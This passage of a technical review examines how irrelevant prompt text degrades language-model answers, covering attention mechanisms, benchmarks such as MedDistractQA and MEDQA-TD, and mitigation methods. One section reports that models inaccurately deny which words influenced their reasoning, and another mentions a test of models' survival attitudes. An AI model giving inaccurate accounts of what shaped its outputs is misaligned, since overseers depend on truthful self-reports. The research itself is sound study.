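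Dilution is therefore mainly a problem of long inputs. *LaPA²* (2025) reports that the weight on a fixed opening passage falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the text, and *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes models' failure to find the right document in larger collections to dilution. Adding one sentence to a vignette has a much smaller effect. If 20 tokens are added to 200 with similar scores, each original weight falls by only 9% of its value. Dilution by length alone also cannot explain why, in arithmetic, a sentence on a related topic does more harm than one about shoe sizes.

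*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that diluted attention may not change what a layer computes. If the added words contribute almost nothing to the weighted sum, the sum shrinks but keeps its proportions, and the model's normalisation step can restore its size.

Lee and colleagues gave a small Qwen reasoning model simple arithmetic problems with misleading text added, and found that the model attended much more to the added text when its answer was wrong. This is a correlation, so the attention may have caused the mistakes, or the model may have attended to the added numbers because it had already started to use them.

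### Words in the prompt become more likely in the answer

A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and softmax converts these logits into probabilities. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 2 to every logit does not change them.

Niu, Yuan and colleagues, who wrote *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that any word in the prompt gets a higher logit as a possible answer, whether or not it has anything to do with the question. They call this contextual entrainment. One of their questions asks what colour mangoes are on the inside. They put one of three kinds of text in front of it:

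- a related fact, that bananas are white on the inside;
- an unrelated fact, that the capital of Canada is Ottawa;
- a random word, "Promotion".

They then compared the logits of the right answer ("orange") and of the word from the added text ("white", "Ottawa" or "Promotion"), with and without that text in the prompt. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B over 15 kinds of fact.

| Added text | Logit of the right answer | Logit of the added word | Probability of the added word |
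| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Related fact | 16.72 → 17.47 | 8.94 → 13.02 | 0.5% → 3% |
| Unrelated fact | 16.68 → 15.45 | 3.05 → 7.96 | 0.008% → 0.25% |
| Random word | 16.69 → 15.52 | 3.19 → 7.19 | 0.03% → 0.35% |

The added word gains 4 to 5 points in every row, even when it is random, so its meaning can't be the only reason. Meaning also affects the size of the gain, since false statements such as "bananas are green" had a stronger effect than true ones. Niu and colleagues found the same increase in all five models they tested.

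Entrainment alone rarely produces a wrong answer to questions like these. After an unrelated fact, the right answer's logit is still 7.5 higher than the added word's on average, which corresponds to odds of about 1,800 to 1 (e^7.5). The table also shows that the right answer's logit falls by more than 1 after unrelated text. A higher logit for the added word "Ottawa" doesn't explain why the logit for the right answer, "orange", falls.

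MedDistractQA's added sentences repeat a term from a wrong option, but the list of options already puts every term in the prompt, and the model usually answers with a letter. None of these experiments tested whether a second mention of "single-stranded DNA" makes the letter A more likely, so entrainment may not explain the MedDistractQA results.

### The heads behind the copying

Niu and colleagues then searched for the attention heads responsible. They attached an on–off gate to each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B and trained the gates to make the model favor the right answer more strongly over the added word, while switching off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, this method selected 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total.

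The added text raised the wrong city's logit from 8.75 to 12.99 with all heads working, but only from 7.87 to 8.01 with the 36 heads switched off. The wrong city's rank among all possible next tokens rose from about 1,757th to 38th with all heads working, but only from 1,707th to 1,290th with the 36 off. The right answer ranked first throughout, so switching off the heads suppressed the entrainment without correcting any answers.

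The list of 36 heads is uncertain. When Niu and colleagues repeated the search five times for the same kind of question, they found between 60 and 96 heads, and any two runs shared only 32% to 55% of the heads that either had found. This weakens their conclusion that each kind of fact has its own heads, since the search can produce different lists even for the same kind of fact.

Later work found that different relations share more of these heads. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, searched the same model for heads to switch off, using a mixture of 19 kinds of relation. Switching off the resulting 80 heads worked as well as switching off sets found for one kind at a time. Zheng and Shi measured the fraction of the right answer's lost lead over the added word that this restored. The shared set scored 1.46 and the specialised sets averaged 1.40.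 A score above 1 means the lead ended up larger than it had been without any added text.

Suppressing entrainment restores little accuracy. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) tested six models on questions such as "Which country is Tokyo in?", preceded by a true statement such as "Paris is part of France."

| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Accuracy without the statement | Accuracy with the statement |
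| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| 2% to 4%, shared by many relations | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |
| A separate set for each relation | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |

Entrainment here is the increase in the average log-probability of the statement's tokens when the model repeats it. The separate sets removed almost all of it, but they recovered only 1.4 of the nearly 17 points of accuracy lost when the statement was added. The same sets also lowered accuracy without the statement, so damage to other abilities may hide part of the benefit. Some of the original loss may also have a cause other than distraction. The accuracy of one base version of Gemma 2 9B, which has no training as an assistant, fell from 61.5% to 7.8%, possibly because it stopped treating the text as a question to answer.

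### How the right answer loses support

Kukreja and colleagues propose the Intrusion Pathway to explain why the right answer's logit falls. They start with the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and put different text in front of it.

| Text in front | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
| --- | --- |
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
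| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers lowers "Berlin" almost as much as the false claim about Munich, but it is much less likely to change the answer because it doesn't promote another city.

A fall in one logit can mislead, and the averages over many questions in the next table show why. The table compares the change in the right answer's logit with the change in its lead over its strongest competitor, after either a short unrelated fact or a Wikipedia paragraph of about 100 tokens.

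| Model | Logit, short text | Lead, short text | Logit, paragraph | Lead, paragraph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

In Llama, four-fifths of the fall in the right answer's logit after a short text was matched by an equal fall in the strongest competitor's logit, so that part did not narrow the gap between them. In Qwen2.5, the short text raised the right answer's logit. The paragraph did harm in all five models by both measures. For some tests, Kukreja and colleagues also chose the most damaging sentence from a pool for each question. Random sentences produced the same pattern but did less damage.

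**Information about the subject stays intact.** The sentence about computers does not seem to affect the answer by disturbing what the model retrieves about Germany. Besides attention heads, each layer contains an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. At the word "Germany", the MLPs add associated information. Kukreja and colleagues measured how strongly these additions favoured the subject's own attributes over another subject's, and found that an irrelevant sentence left the measure practically unchanged. The model also continued to depend on this information. Cancelling the early MLP additions at the subject lowered the right answer's logit by 3.1 to 5.5 points without the irrelevant text and by 3.1 to 4.6 with it. The MLPs also add information at "computers", so the model holds associations for both words.

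**Some attention heads copy words from the added text to the end of the prompt**, where the model predicts the next word. When the researchers kept a head's attention weights fixed but replaced the information it read at one position with that of another word, the head's output shifted towards the replacement. Much of the copying depended on a repeated pattern. If word A came before word B earlier and then appears again, B is a natural continuation. Without the repetition, 7% to 26% of the effect remained.

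This copying doesn't account for the loss either. When Kukreja and colleagues stopped eight copying heads from reading an irrelevant sentence, the right answer's logit changed by about 0.1 in Pythia and by 0.01 or less in the other four models.

**Support from the question weakens.** The researchers next looked for heads that attend to the irrelevant text and also contribute less to the right answer when it is present. They gave each head the score

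average of a × max(0, c_clean − c_added),

where a is the share of the head's attention that goes from the last position to the added text, and c is its direct contribution to the right answer's logit, without and with that text. They call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads.

These heads were chosen because they lose support for the right answer, so the loss is expected on the questions used to choose them. Kukreja and colleagues split each head's output into a part from the added text and a part from everything else. The part from the added text promoted words like "Computers" but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". The loss came from the other part, which includes "Germany", "capital" and the last position. In the negation experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the model also contained signals both for and against an answer, and their relative strength decided the result.

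The heads' combined support for the right answer fell by 2.95 in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, but by only 0.06 in Llama 3.1 8B. Dilution may contribute in GPT-2 XL, where the words that state the relation, such as "capital", lost 9 percentage points of attention. In Llama, those words lost only 1 point, and the added text took 9 points, nearly all from a meaningless marker at the start of the prompt where heads often place unused attention. Part of the drop in support comes from having any text before the question, because much of it disappeared when the baseline was the question preceded by neutral filler instead of the question alone.

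The experiments don't show that copying leads to the loss of support, although the word "pathway" suggests it. Kukreja and colleagues replaced the copied information that reaches the intrusion heads with the corresponding information from a clean run, and the log-probability of the right answer changed by at most 0.005. The heads seem to read the added text directly.

They also found that none of the top 20 intrusion heads in Llama were among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues published. This doesn't show that the mechanisms are separate, because two random sets of these sizes would have no head in common about half the time.

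### Reversing the damage

The researchers then tried to restore the accuracy that models lost when irrelevant text was added to four tasks. GSM-IC and GSM-DC are the arithmetic tests, HotpotQA asks questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and PubMedQA asks about medical research abstracts. They tested the four larger models and left out GPT-2 XL. Recovery is the share of the lost accuracy that they restored.

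| Intervention | GSM-IC | GSM-DC | PubMedQA | HotpotQA | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final state replaced | 108.8% | 96.7% | 99.3% | 85.5% | 97.6% |
| About ten heads masked | 58.5% | 57.3% | 63.3% | 48.5% | 56.9% |
| Twenty heads masked | 27.8% | 28.8% | 35.9% | 29.5% | 30.5% |

For the replacement, Kukreja and colleagues ran each question with and without the irrelevant text. At every step of the answer in the run with the irrelevant text, they swapped in the model's internal state at the last position from the run without it. This is useful as a diagnostic test but not as a remedy, because it requires a clean copy of the question, and anyone who had one could use the model's answer to that. The high recovery is less surprising than it sounds because the researchers replaced the state near the end of the network (layer 30 of 32 in Llama), where it already largely determines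 the next word.

Masking does not require a clean run. The researchers chose about ten intrusion heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, and excluded heads that are important for finding useful information in the prompt. They then blocked attention from the last position to the context in the chosen heads. Masking the top twenty intrusion heads, including those that also help find useful information, recovered much less accuracy.

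The average of 57% is uncertain for several reasons:

- The appendix gives a recovery of 45% for PubMedQA when it compares all three interventions under the same conditions, against 63% in the main results. With two irrelevant abstracts, the mask helped only one of the four models.
- All the clean and distracted accuracies for HotpotQA and PubMedQA are even percentages, which would fit tests of 50 questions. Many of the masked accuracies are odd, which 50 questions can't produce. The researchers may have tested the mask on a different number of questions.
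- On factual prompts like the one about Germany, masking ten heads raised the right answer's logit in Llama by only 0.009 to 0.015, a tiny part of the original loss. Masking twenty raised it by about 0.15, yet recovered less accuracy on the four tasks. The gains on those tasks may therefore have a different cause from the one traced in the short prompts.

A developer would also have to specify which part of the prompt is context, because the mask cannot separate relevant text from irrelevant text. When Kukreja and colleagues combined useful and irrelevant text and masked all of it in a set of twenty such heads, the right answer became less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Medical vignettes also mix useful and irrelevant text, often within a sentence. Blocking attention to one distracting sentence in a medical question avoids this problem only because someone has already identified the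 sentence.

The five models that Kukreja and colleagues studied in detail have at most 8 billion parameters and no training as assistants. In the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, masking ten heads changed the right answer's logit by +0.006 after a short text and −0.017 after a long one, so the mask had practically no effect on these prompts. The researchers tried the state replacement, but not the mask, on larger open models, up to Qwen2.5 72B. Nobody has shown the same mechanism in a full patient case or in a large commercial model, whose internal states outsiders can't inspect. PubMedQA comes closest to medicine, but its irrelevant material consists of whole abstracts, not a remark about a patient's countertops.

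## Whether larger models and longer reasoning help

Larger models, or models that reason before they answer, might handle irrelevant text better than the small models in which researchers traced these mechanisms.

Written reasoning could help by letting a model consider a detail and reject it, as gpt-oss-120b did with the granite countertops. It could also harm, because a detail that enters the reasoning can affect every later step, as the neighbour's shopping did in the problem about Maria's soap.

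More capable models lose less accuracy when the added text is plainly unrelated to the question, but they can still lose a lot when it resembles the question. The effect of longer reasoning is less clear. Wrong answers often come with long chains of thought, but few experiments show that the length caused the error.

### Random text and related text

In MedDistractQA, models with higher accuracy on the original questions lost less accuracy when distractions were added. In the NOTA study by Bedi and colleagues, the two reasoning models lost the least. Lee and colleagues made a broader comparison of seven reasoning models on 2,766 questions from eleven existing tests. The tests cover document search, mathematics, science, logic, social bias, attitudes such as a wish to survive, and retail and airline tasks that require tools.

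Each question came in four versions: alone, with random documents, with logged conversations between a chatbot and other users, and with text that resembles the question but doesn't help answer it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the related text, except for the document searches, which already came with misleading passages. A language model then checked whether the added text changed the correct answer or gave it away, and this check removed 2.7% of the questions.

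| Model | Score, question alone | Random documents | Random chats | Related text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | −9.0% | −19.6% | −38.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | −25.3% | −17.9% | −34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | −15.1% | −23.8% | −30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | −7.6% | −19.3% | −35.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 58.8 | −15.2% | −16.1% | −40.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.4 | −22.6% | −20.4% | −43.9% |
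| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 32.4 | −64.2% | −29.2% | −80.6% |

Losses are percentages of each model's clean score, which is its score when given the question alone. Random documents lowered the two Gemini models' scores by less than 10% and the weakest model's by 64%. DeepSeek-R1 lost 25%, so a high clean score doesn't guarantee a small loss. Related text lowered every model's score by at least 30%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest clean score, lost more than the three models with the next-highest clean scores.

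The abstract reports a drop of "up to 80%" in state-of-the-art models, but that figure is for the distilled 8B model. It also depends on Lee and colleagues' use of the harmonic mean, which is 11 divided by the sum of 1/score over the eleven tests. One very low score can pull this mean down sharply, and the distilled model's score on the retail tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, its overall loss would be 45% instead of 81%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's would be 29% instead of 38%.

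The loss from related text also varied greatly from test to test. On MultihopRAG, a document search test, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.0 to 33.0, while gpt-oss-120b fell only from 77.0 to 72.4. On the AIME mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.2 with related text and 81.3 with random documents.

Lee and colleagues write that random text alone is enough to make a model misbehave, and cite Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop from 94.0 to 60.5 on the test of social bias. In their table, however, that drop occurred with related text. Random documents lowered the score to 90.0, and random chats lowered it to 84.0. The test of survival instinct supports the claim better, since random chats lowered the same model's score from 84.4 to 53.7.

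The researchers also ran the models as agents, which plan several steps and can call tools such as a document search or a calculator. The agents did better than the plain models on clean questions but worse when any of the three kinds of text was added. Lee and colleagues suggest that an agent relies on what its tools return, and that an error in one step becomes input for the next. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison doesn't test either.

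### Long reasoning and wrong answers

Lee and colleagues then sorted the added texts by their similarity to the question. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the chains of thought grew longer. The length of the added text didn't explain this, since replies were slightly shorter when the added text was longer. Lee and colleagues conclude that more reasoning makes a distracted model less accurate.

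The results don't establish that longer reasoning lowers accuracy. Related text could separately lower accuracy and lengthen the reasoning, for example by giving the model more material to check. Lee and colleagues set the reasoning level to high wherever a model allowed a choice, so they didn't compare answers to the same questions at a lower level.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks deliberately built so that accuracy falls as a model reasons longer. "Test-time compute" is the computation a model uses while answering. One group of tasks asks for a simple count and adds irrelevant details. An example from the University of Edinburgh's *Why more thinking isn’t always better* is "You have an apple and an orange. How many fruits do you have?" The answer is 2. Lee and colleagues quote a similar problem about a cat and a dog, in which the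 added sentence gives a 46% probability that the cat weighs 325 grams and the dog 148 grams.

Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate on a counting question of this kind as they reasoned longer. According to *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Claude models became increasingly distracted by irrelevant information, while OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractors but relied too much on how a problem was framed. The o-series errors seem closer to those on mARC-QA, where a familiar cue suggested the wrong answer.

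In another group of tasks, models predicted a number from several features, some of them misleading. When models reasoned longer, they relied less on sensible starting assumptions and more on features that merely happened to correlate with the answer. This fits the idea that longer reasoning gives an irrelevant detail more chances to enter the argument.

A comment on the LessWrong version of *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* objects that the researchers control for the difficulty of the question but not for whether the model got stuck in a particular case. A model that has made a mistake may write more because it can't reconcile its results, and then the error causes the length. This objection applies when reply length varies naturally, but it is much weaker when the researchers set the length.

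In MedMisBench, where the researchers did set the reasoning level, a higher one helped GPT-5.4 slightly and made Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite worse.

### When irrelevant text shortens the reasoning

Irrelevant text can also make a model reason less. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five models on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems under four conditions. The problem appeared alone, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, after a conversation about another problem, or together with a second problem that the model also had to solve. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of reasoning tokens per problem in brackets.

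| Model | Alone | After Shakespeare | After another problem | With a second problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% (23,090) | 80.3% (19,879) | 82.5% (21,693) | 67.0% (13,653) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% (29,615) | 70.8% (23,380) | 72.8% (30,421) | 65.0% (19,630) |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 74.5% (28,771) | 67.8% (16,415) | 67.0% (17,404) | 62.4% (20,165) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% (24,180) | 64.0% (11,876) | 69.3% (19,831) | 64.0% (17,408) |
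| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% (9,240) | 67.0% (6,252) | 71.0% (7,530) | 52.8% (5,635) |

The last column shows the largest losses, but a second problem isn't a distractor, because the model has to divide its effort between the two. The Shakespeare text is a fairer test of distraction. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model, lost only 2.5 points when the problem came after that text, which could be chance on 400 problems. The other four models lost between 4 and 10 points.

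All five models reasoned less when text from Shakespeare's plays came before the problem. Even a few hundred irrelevant tokens, about the length of a long vignette, cut Qwen3.5's reasoning by 18% on easier mathematics problems. The subject of the text made little difference. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced the plays with mathematical lemmas and proofs, the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5 stayed within a point of the Shakespeare results. In the short arithmetic problems, by contrast, related sentences did much more harm than unrelated ones.

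Shorter reasoning doesn't always lead to more errors. Gemini 3 Flash shortened its reasoning the most, by 74%, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, after a conversation about another question. Its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%, so most of the missing reasoning had been unnecessary. After text from Shakespeare, gpt-oss-120b shortened its reasoning on the same test by 66%, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. In repeated runs on 30 of the olympiad problems, accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard ones.

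The chains of thought show little sign of confusion. One suggests that a problem might come from *Coriolanus*, then continues with the mathematics. The models mainly cut back on checking their answers. On easier problems, adding Shakespeare text to the prompt shortened Qwen3 32B's reasoning by 12% before the first candidate answer and by 36% after it.

To test whether irrelevant text itself makes a model check its work less, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished chains of thought, removed the last 64 tokens, and let the model continue with or without irrelevant text in the prompt, keeping everything else the same. Without the text, Qwen3 32B stopped reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases. With 16,000 irrelevant tokens, it stopped in 46% and used words such as "wait" and "but" less often. Its reported confidence in the same partial solutions was also higher with the irrelevant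 text.

Rodionov and colleagues describe the same trend in two other models, but their figures for Gemma 4 show that adding Shakespeare's plays had almost no effect. Gemma 4 finished 16.1% of the chains taken from the Shakespeare condition whether or not the plays were included. An earlier conversation did make it stop sooner.

### Whether more reasoning recovers the loss

If the models fail because they check too little, making them check again should help. Rodionov and colleagues added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of the reasoning the models had written after Shakespeare, and let them continue.

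| Condition | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After Shakespeare | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| Checked again, Shakespeare still in the prompt | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Checked again, Shakespeare removed | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Problem alone from the start | 72.7% | 74.5% |

Checking again with the plays still in the prompt raised the score by only about 1 point, or a handful of problems. It helped Gemma 4 considerably more after the plays were removed. Extra reasoning therefore did no harm here, but the irrelevant text seems to have made it less effective.

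An opening prompt that demanded maximum effort raised accuracy after the Shakespeare text by 3 to 4 points for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, but lowered it by 2 points for gpt-oss-120b. The gains didn't correspond to longer reasoning, since Qwen3.5 used slightly fewer tokens than it did without the prompt and gpt-oss-120b used 14% more.

A training experiment gives the best evidence that shorter reasoning isn't the main reason irrelevant text lowers accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, on examples preceded by irrelevant text so that it would keep reasoning at its usual length. After 32,000 tokens of earlier conversation, the trained model wrote 2,606 reasoning tokens per problem, compared with 2,869 for the problem alone, but its accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 89.8%. The original model cut its reasoning by 40% under the same conditions, and its accuracy fell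 slightly less, from 94.5% to 89.1%.

### Reasoning about pictures

In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared models that interpret pictures with versions trained to reason. They added a true but irrelevant element to 506 pictures, including charts, geometry problems and medical images, and had people check that the correct answer stayed the same. Qwen2.5-VL lost 6.3 points, while five reasoning models built on it lost 8.1 to 12.8. Qwen3-VL lost 1.2 points and its reasoning version 4.0. Blurring and similar damage to the pictures produced no such consistent gap, so the reasoning versions weren't simply worse at handling altered pictures. Five of the six reasoning models mentioned the added element more often than their base models did, and one mentioned it equally often. Mentions were more common in wrong answers,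 but a model that writes more also has more room to mention things, so the counts alone don't show that the reasoning caused the errors. Among commercial models, GPT-5 lost 3.6 points and the older GPT-4o lost 7.5. Training a small model to reason can therefore make distraction worse, even though a stronger model is less affected by it.

### Whether a model can identify what influenced it

Counting mentions also misses any influence that the model doesn't write down. For example, including Shakespeare in the prompt shortened chains of thought that hardly referred to him. One could instead ask the model which words affected its answer. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such reports are.

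Researchers deleted one earlier word from a chain of thought that a model had written and checked whether the most probable next word changed. If it did, they asked the same model whether deleting that word would make a difference. In one example, deleting "and" lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, making "significant" the most probable next word at 12.1%. When asked, the model said the deletion would not change anything.

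Two Qwen3.5 models wrongly denied the influence of 31% to 80% of such words, and two Gemma 3 models denied 11% to 46%, depending on the model and the test. The larger models were no better. Qwen3.5 9B denied at least as many as the 4B version on all three tests, and Gemma 3 27B denied more than the 12B version on two of the three.

These rates exaggerate how often a model is unaware of something important. Swapping "complete" for "significant" may not affect the argument, and few people could predict which "and" would change such a choice. Human annotators judged 87% of a sample of the denied words superfluous to the reasoning. The model may have correctly answered the more natural question of whether the word matters to the argument.

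A second version of the test measured how words in the question affected the whole reply, and the models denied the influence of between 9% and 68% of the influential words. This version has a similar weakness. Jiang and colleagues counted a word as influential if deleting it changed the average log-probability of the reply's tokens by at least 0.1, but they asked the model whether the reply's claim or numbers would change. A reply can become less probable without reaching a different conclusion. The instructions also told the model that common function words are almost always filler, which encourages denials.

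The results are still a reason not to rely on a model's own account of what influenced its answer. If the chain of thought never mentions a detail, asking the model afterwards won't establish whether that detail affected the answer.

### The newest models

A search found no distraction tests of the strongest models of late 2026. The newest models tested date from late 2025 and the first half of 2026. Those tested with long irrelevant text are Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. Those tested on medical questions with added details include GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those tested on negated questions include Claude Opus 4.7, which still did badly on one ambiguous wording.

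Within these limits, plainly irrelevant text affects more capable models less, sometimes too little to measure. Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.6% on GPQA-Diamond both with and without the Shakespeare text. But a small loss from one kind of text doesn't imply a small loss from another. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, related text lowered the weakest model's score only 1.3 times as much as random documents did, but it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score four times as much. Much of the text that still misleads strong models looks as if it belongs to the problem.

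A strong current model will therefore probably ignore a remark that a patient likes documentaries. A test that uses only such remarks could give the model a nearly perfect score and miss the errors it would make with a plausible symptom that belongs to someone else or a laboratory value from the wrong patient.

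## Methods for reducing distraction

Any remedy for distraction needs two measurements: the accuracy it restores when a question contains a distractor, and the accuracy it costs on clean questions. If a method restores *g* points on questions with a distractor and costs *c* points on clean ones, it raises overall accuracy only when the share of questions with a distractor exceeds

*c* / (*g* + *c*).

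A method that restores 10 points and costs 2 is therefore worth using only if more than one question in six contains a distractor.

Telling a model to ignore irrelevant text takes almost no effort, but it made no difference in the medical tests. Having the model rewrite the question first helps some models a great deal and others hardly at all. Blocking a model's attention to the distracting sentence improves results most consistently, but it requires access to the model's internals and can remove a detail that matters.

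### MEDQA-TD, a harder test

*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies on the same medical questions. It introduced a new test set, MEDQA-TD ("MedQA with Targeted Distractors"), which adds one bystander or figurative sentence to each MedQA vignette, as MedDistractQA does, but keeps only the most misleading sentence from a large pool.

For each wrong option, gpt-oss-120b wrote eight candidate sentences of each type. It then checked which options each candidate brought to mind, and the researchers dropped any that pointed to the correct one. Finally, gpt-oss-120b answered the question with each remaining candidate in place. Hong and colleagues kept the sentence with the largest value of

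log P(wrong option) − log P(correct option),

where the wrong option can be any of the three.

Nine open models, including medical and reasoning models, lost 19 to 32 points on each type of distractor. On MedDistractQA, the same models lost 7 to 13 points on average. Two PhD students in geriatric epidemiology reviewed 100 of the altered questions and found none in which the correct answer had changed. Up to about 3% of the questions could still have such errors, but that is far too few to explain the losses.

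The losses overstate the harm from an ordinary distractor, because each distracting sentence was the most damaging of up to 24 candidates. In two of the models, choosing the most damaging wrong option and then the most damaging wording each lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 6.1 points compared with a random choice. The sentence also comes at the end of the vignette, where it lowered all nine models' accuracy more than at the beginning or in the middle.

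MEDQA-TD also provides two checks that Vishwanath and colleagues didn't report for MedDistractQA. First, misled models chose the option that the added sentence points to between 2.4 and 3.6 times as often as on the clean questions. Second, when the added sentence pointed to the correct option, four models averaged 78.5% accuracy, compared with about 65% on clean questions and 40.8% with the usual distractors. The added sentence therefore works largely as a cue, which can raise accuracy as well as lower it.

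### Telling the model what to ignore

The simplest remedy is an instruction that Shi and colleagues tried, "Feel free to ignore irrelevant conditions in the problem description." It can help with arithmetic. On two-step GSM-IC problems, it raised accuracy from 70.7% to 82.4% for text-davinci-003 and from 87.0% to 89.2% for the later GPT-3.5 Turbo. On MEDQA-TD, it lowered accuracy by half a percentage point or less for all three models that Hong and colleagues tried it on.

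The arithmetic figures come from Wu, Shen and Jiang (2024), in *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions*, who argue that the instruction is weak because it doesn't name the irrelevant text. Their method, I³C, has three steps:

1. A program splits the problem into statements with at most one quantity each and converts them into vectors. It measures how similar each statement is to the question and to the other statements. If either cosine similarity is below 0.5, the statement becomes a suspect.
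2. A prompt asks the model whether each suspect is relevant to solving the problem.
3. The model's verdicts go in front of the problem, with an instruction to ignore the irrelevant statements.

In one example, Steve is 5 feet 6 inches tall and grows 6 inches, Mary is 5 feet tall, and the question is how tall Steve is in inches. The similarity measure flags both Mary's height and Steve's growth as possibly irrelevant. The model then has to classify the growth as relevant to reach the correct answer of 72.

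I³C raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 87.0% to 92.7% on the two-step problems and from 82.0% to 88.6% on longer ones. It also raised accuracy on the ordinary GSM8K problems, from 78.6% to 82.0%.

The medical results are much worse. Hong and colleagues used a version that has the model judge every sentence, without the similarity measure. Compared with an ordinary chain of thought, it lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 5.5 points on MEDQA-TD and by 0.7 to 8.0 points on clean questions. The medical model Meerkat lost the most accuracy, and it gave its verdicts in the requested format only 37% of the time. But Llama 3.1 8B, which did so 99% of the time, didn't benefit either.

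A model may correctly identify a detail as irrelevant and still be misled by it, as happened with one MEDQA-TD question. The right answer is smudge cells, which are white blood cells that have burst on the microscope slide. One wrong option is teardrop cells, which are misshapen red blood cells, and the sentence added to the question says that the patient's aunt has a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers. Llama 3.1 8B called the parrot a red herring in its chain of thought, but then used it as a clue and chose teardrop cells.

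If a model writes that a sentence about a parrot is irrelevant, that sentence is still in the prompt, and the attention heads can attend to it at every later word, including the answer. Mentioning the parrot again may even make the distraction slightly worse, because words already in the text become more likely in the output.

### Rewriting the question

*System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023) proposes removing irrelevant text before the model answers. The model first receives the whole prompt and extracts the question and the useful parts of the text. It then answers from the extract alone. The method is named after "System 2", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for slow, deliberate thinking.

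In one arithmetic problem, Megan has 5 pieces of candy, and Mary has three times as many and then adds 10. The problem also includes the irrelevant detail that Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. Llama 2 70B included Max's books in its equation and concluded that Mary has 328 pieces of candy. When it rewrote the problem before solving it, it left out Max and gave the correct answer, 25.

System 2 Attention raised this model's accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3% on GSM-IC problems with a related irrelevant sentence. Weston and Sukhbaatar also tested trivia questions in which the user suggests or rejects an answer. The method raised accuracy on these from 62.8% to 80.3%, close to the 82.0% the model scored without the user's opinion. When the prompt for the final answer contained both the original text and the extract, accuracy was only 74.5%. This supports the explanation that a distractor can lower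 accuracy as long as it remains in the prompt.

On medical questions, success depends on whether the model leaves the distractor out of its extract. Hong and colleagues counted a distractor as kept if the extract contained at least 80% of its content words.

| Model | Extracts that kept the distractor | MEDQA-TD, original text | MEDQA-TD, extract | Change on clean questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
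| Phi-4 | 8% to 12% | 50.7% | 66.8% | +0.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% to 37% | 40.7% | 55.7% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 86% to 91% | 33.7% | 36.5% | +0.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 99% to 100% | 19.9% | 21.0% | not tested |

Phi-4, the largest of these models and the most accurate on clean questions, gained 16 points with no offsetting loss. Qwen3 8B was slightly more accurate than Llama on clean questions but gained far less, because it copied nearly every distractor into its extract. A model that answers exam questions well may therefore still rewrite them poorly.

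### Training with distractors

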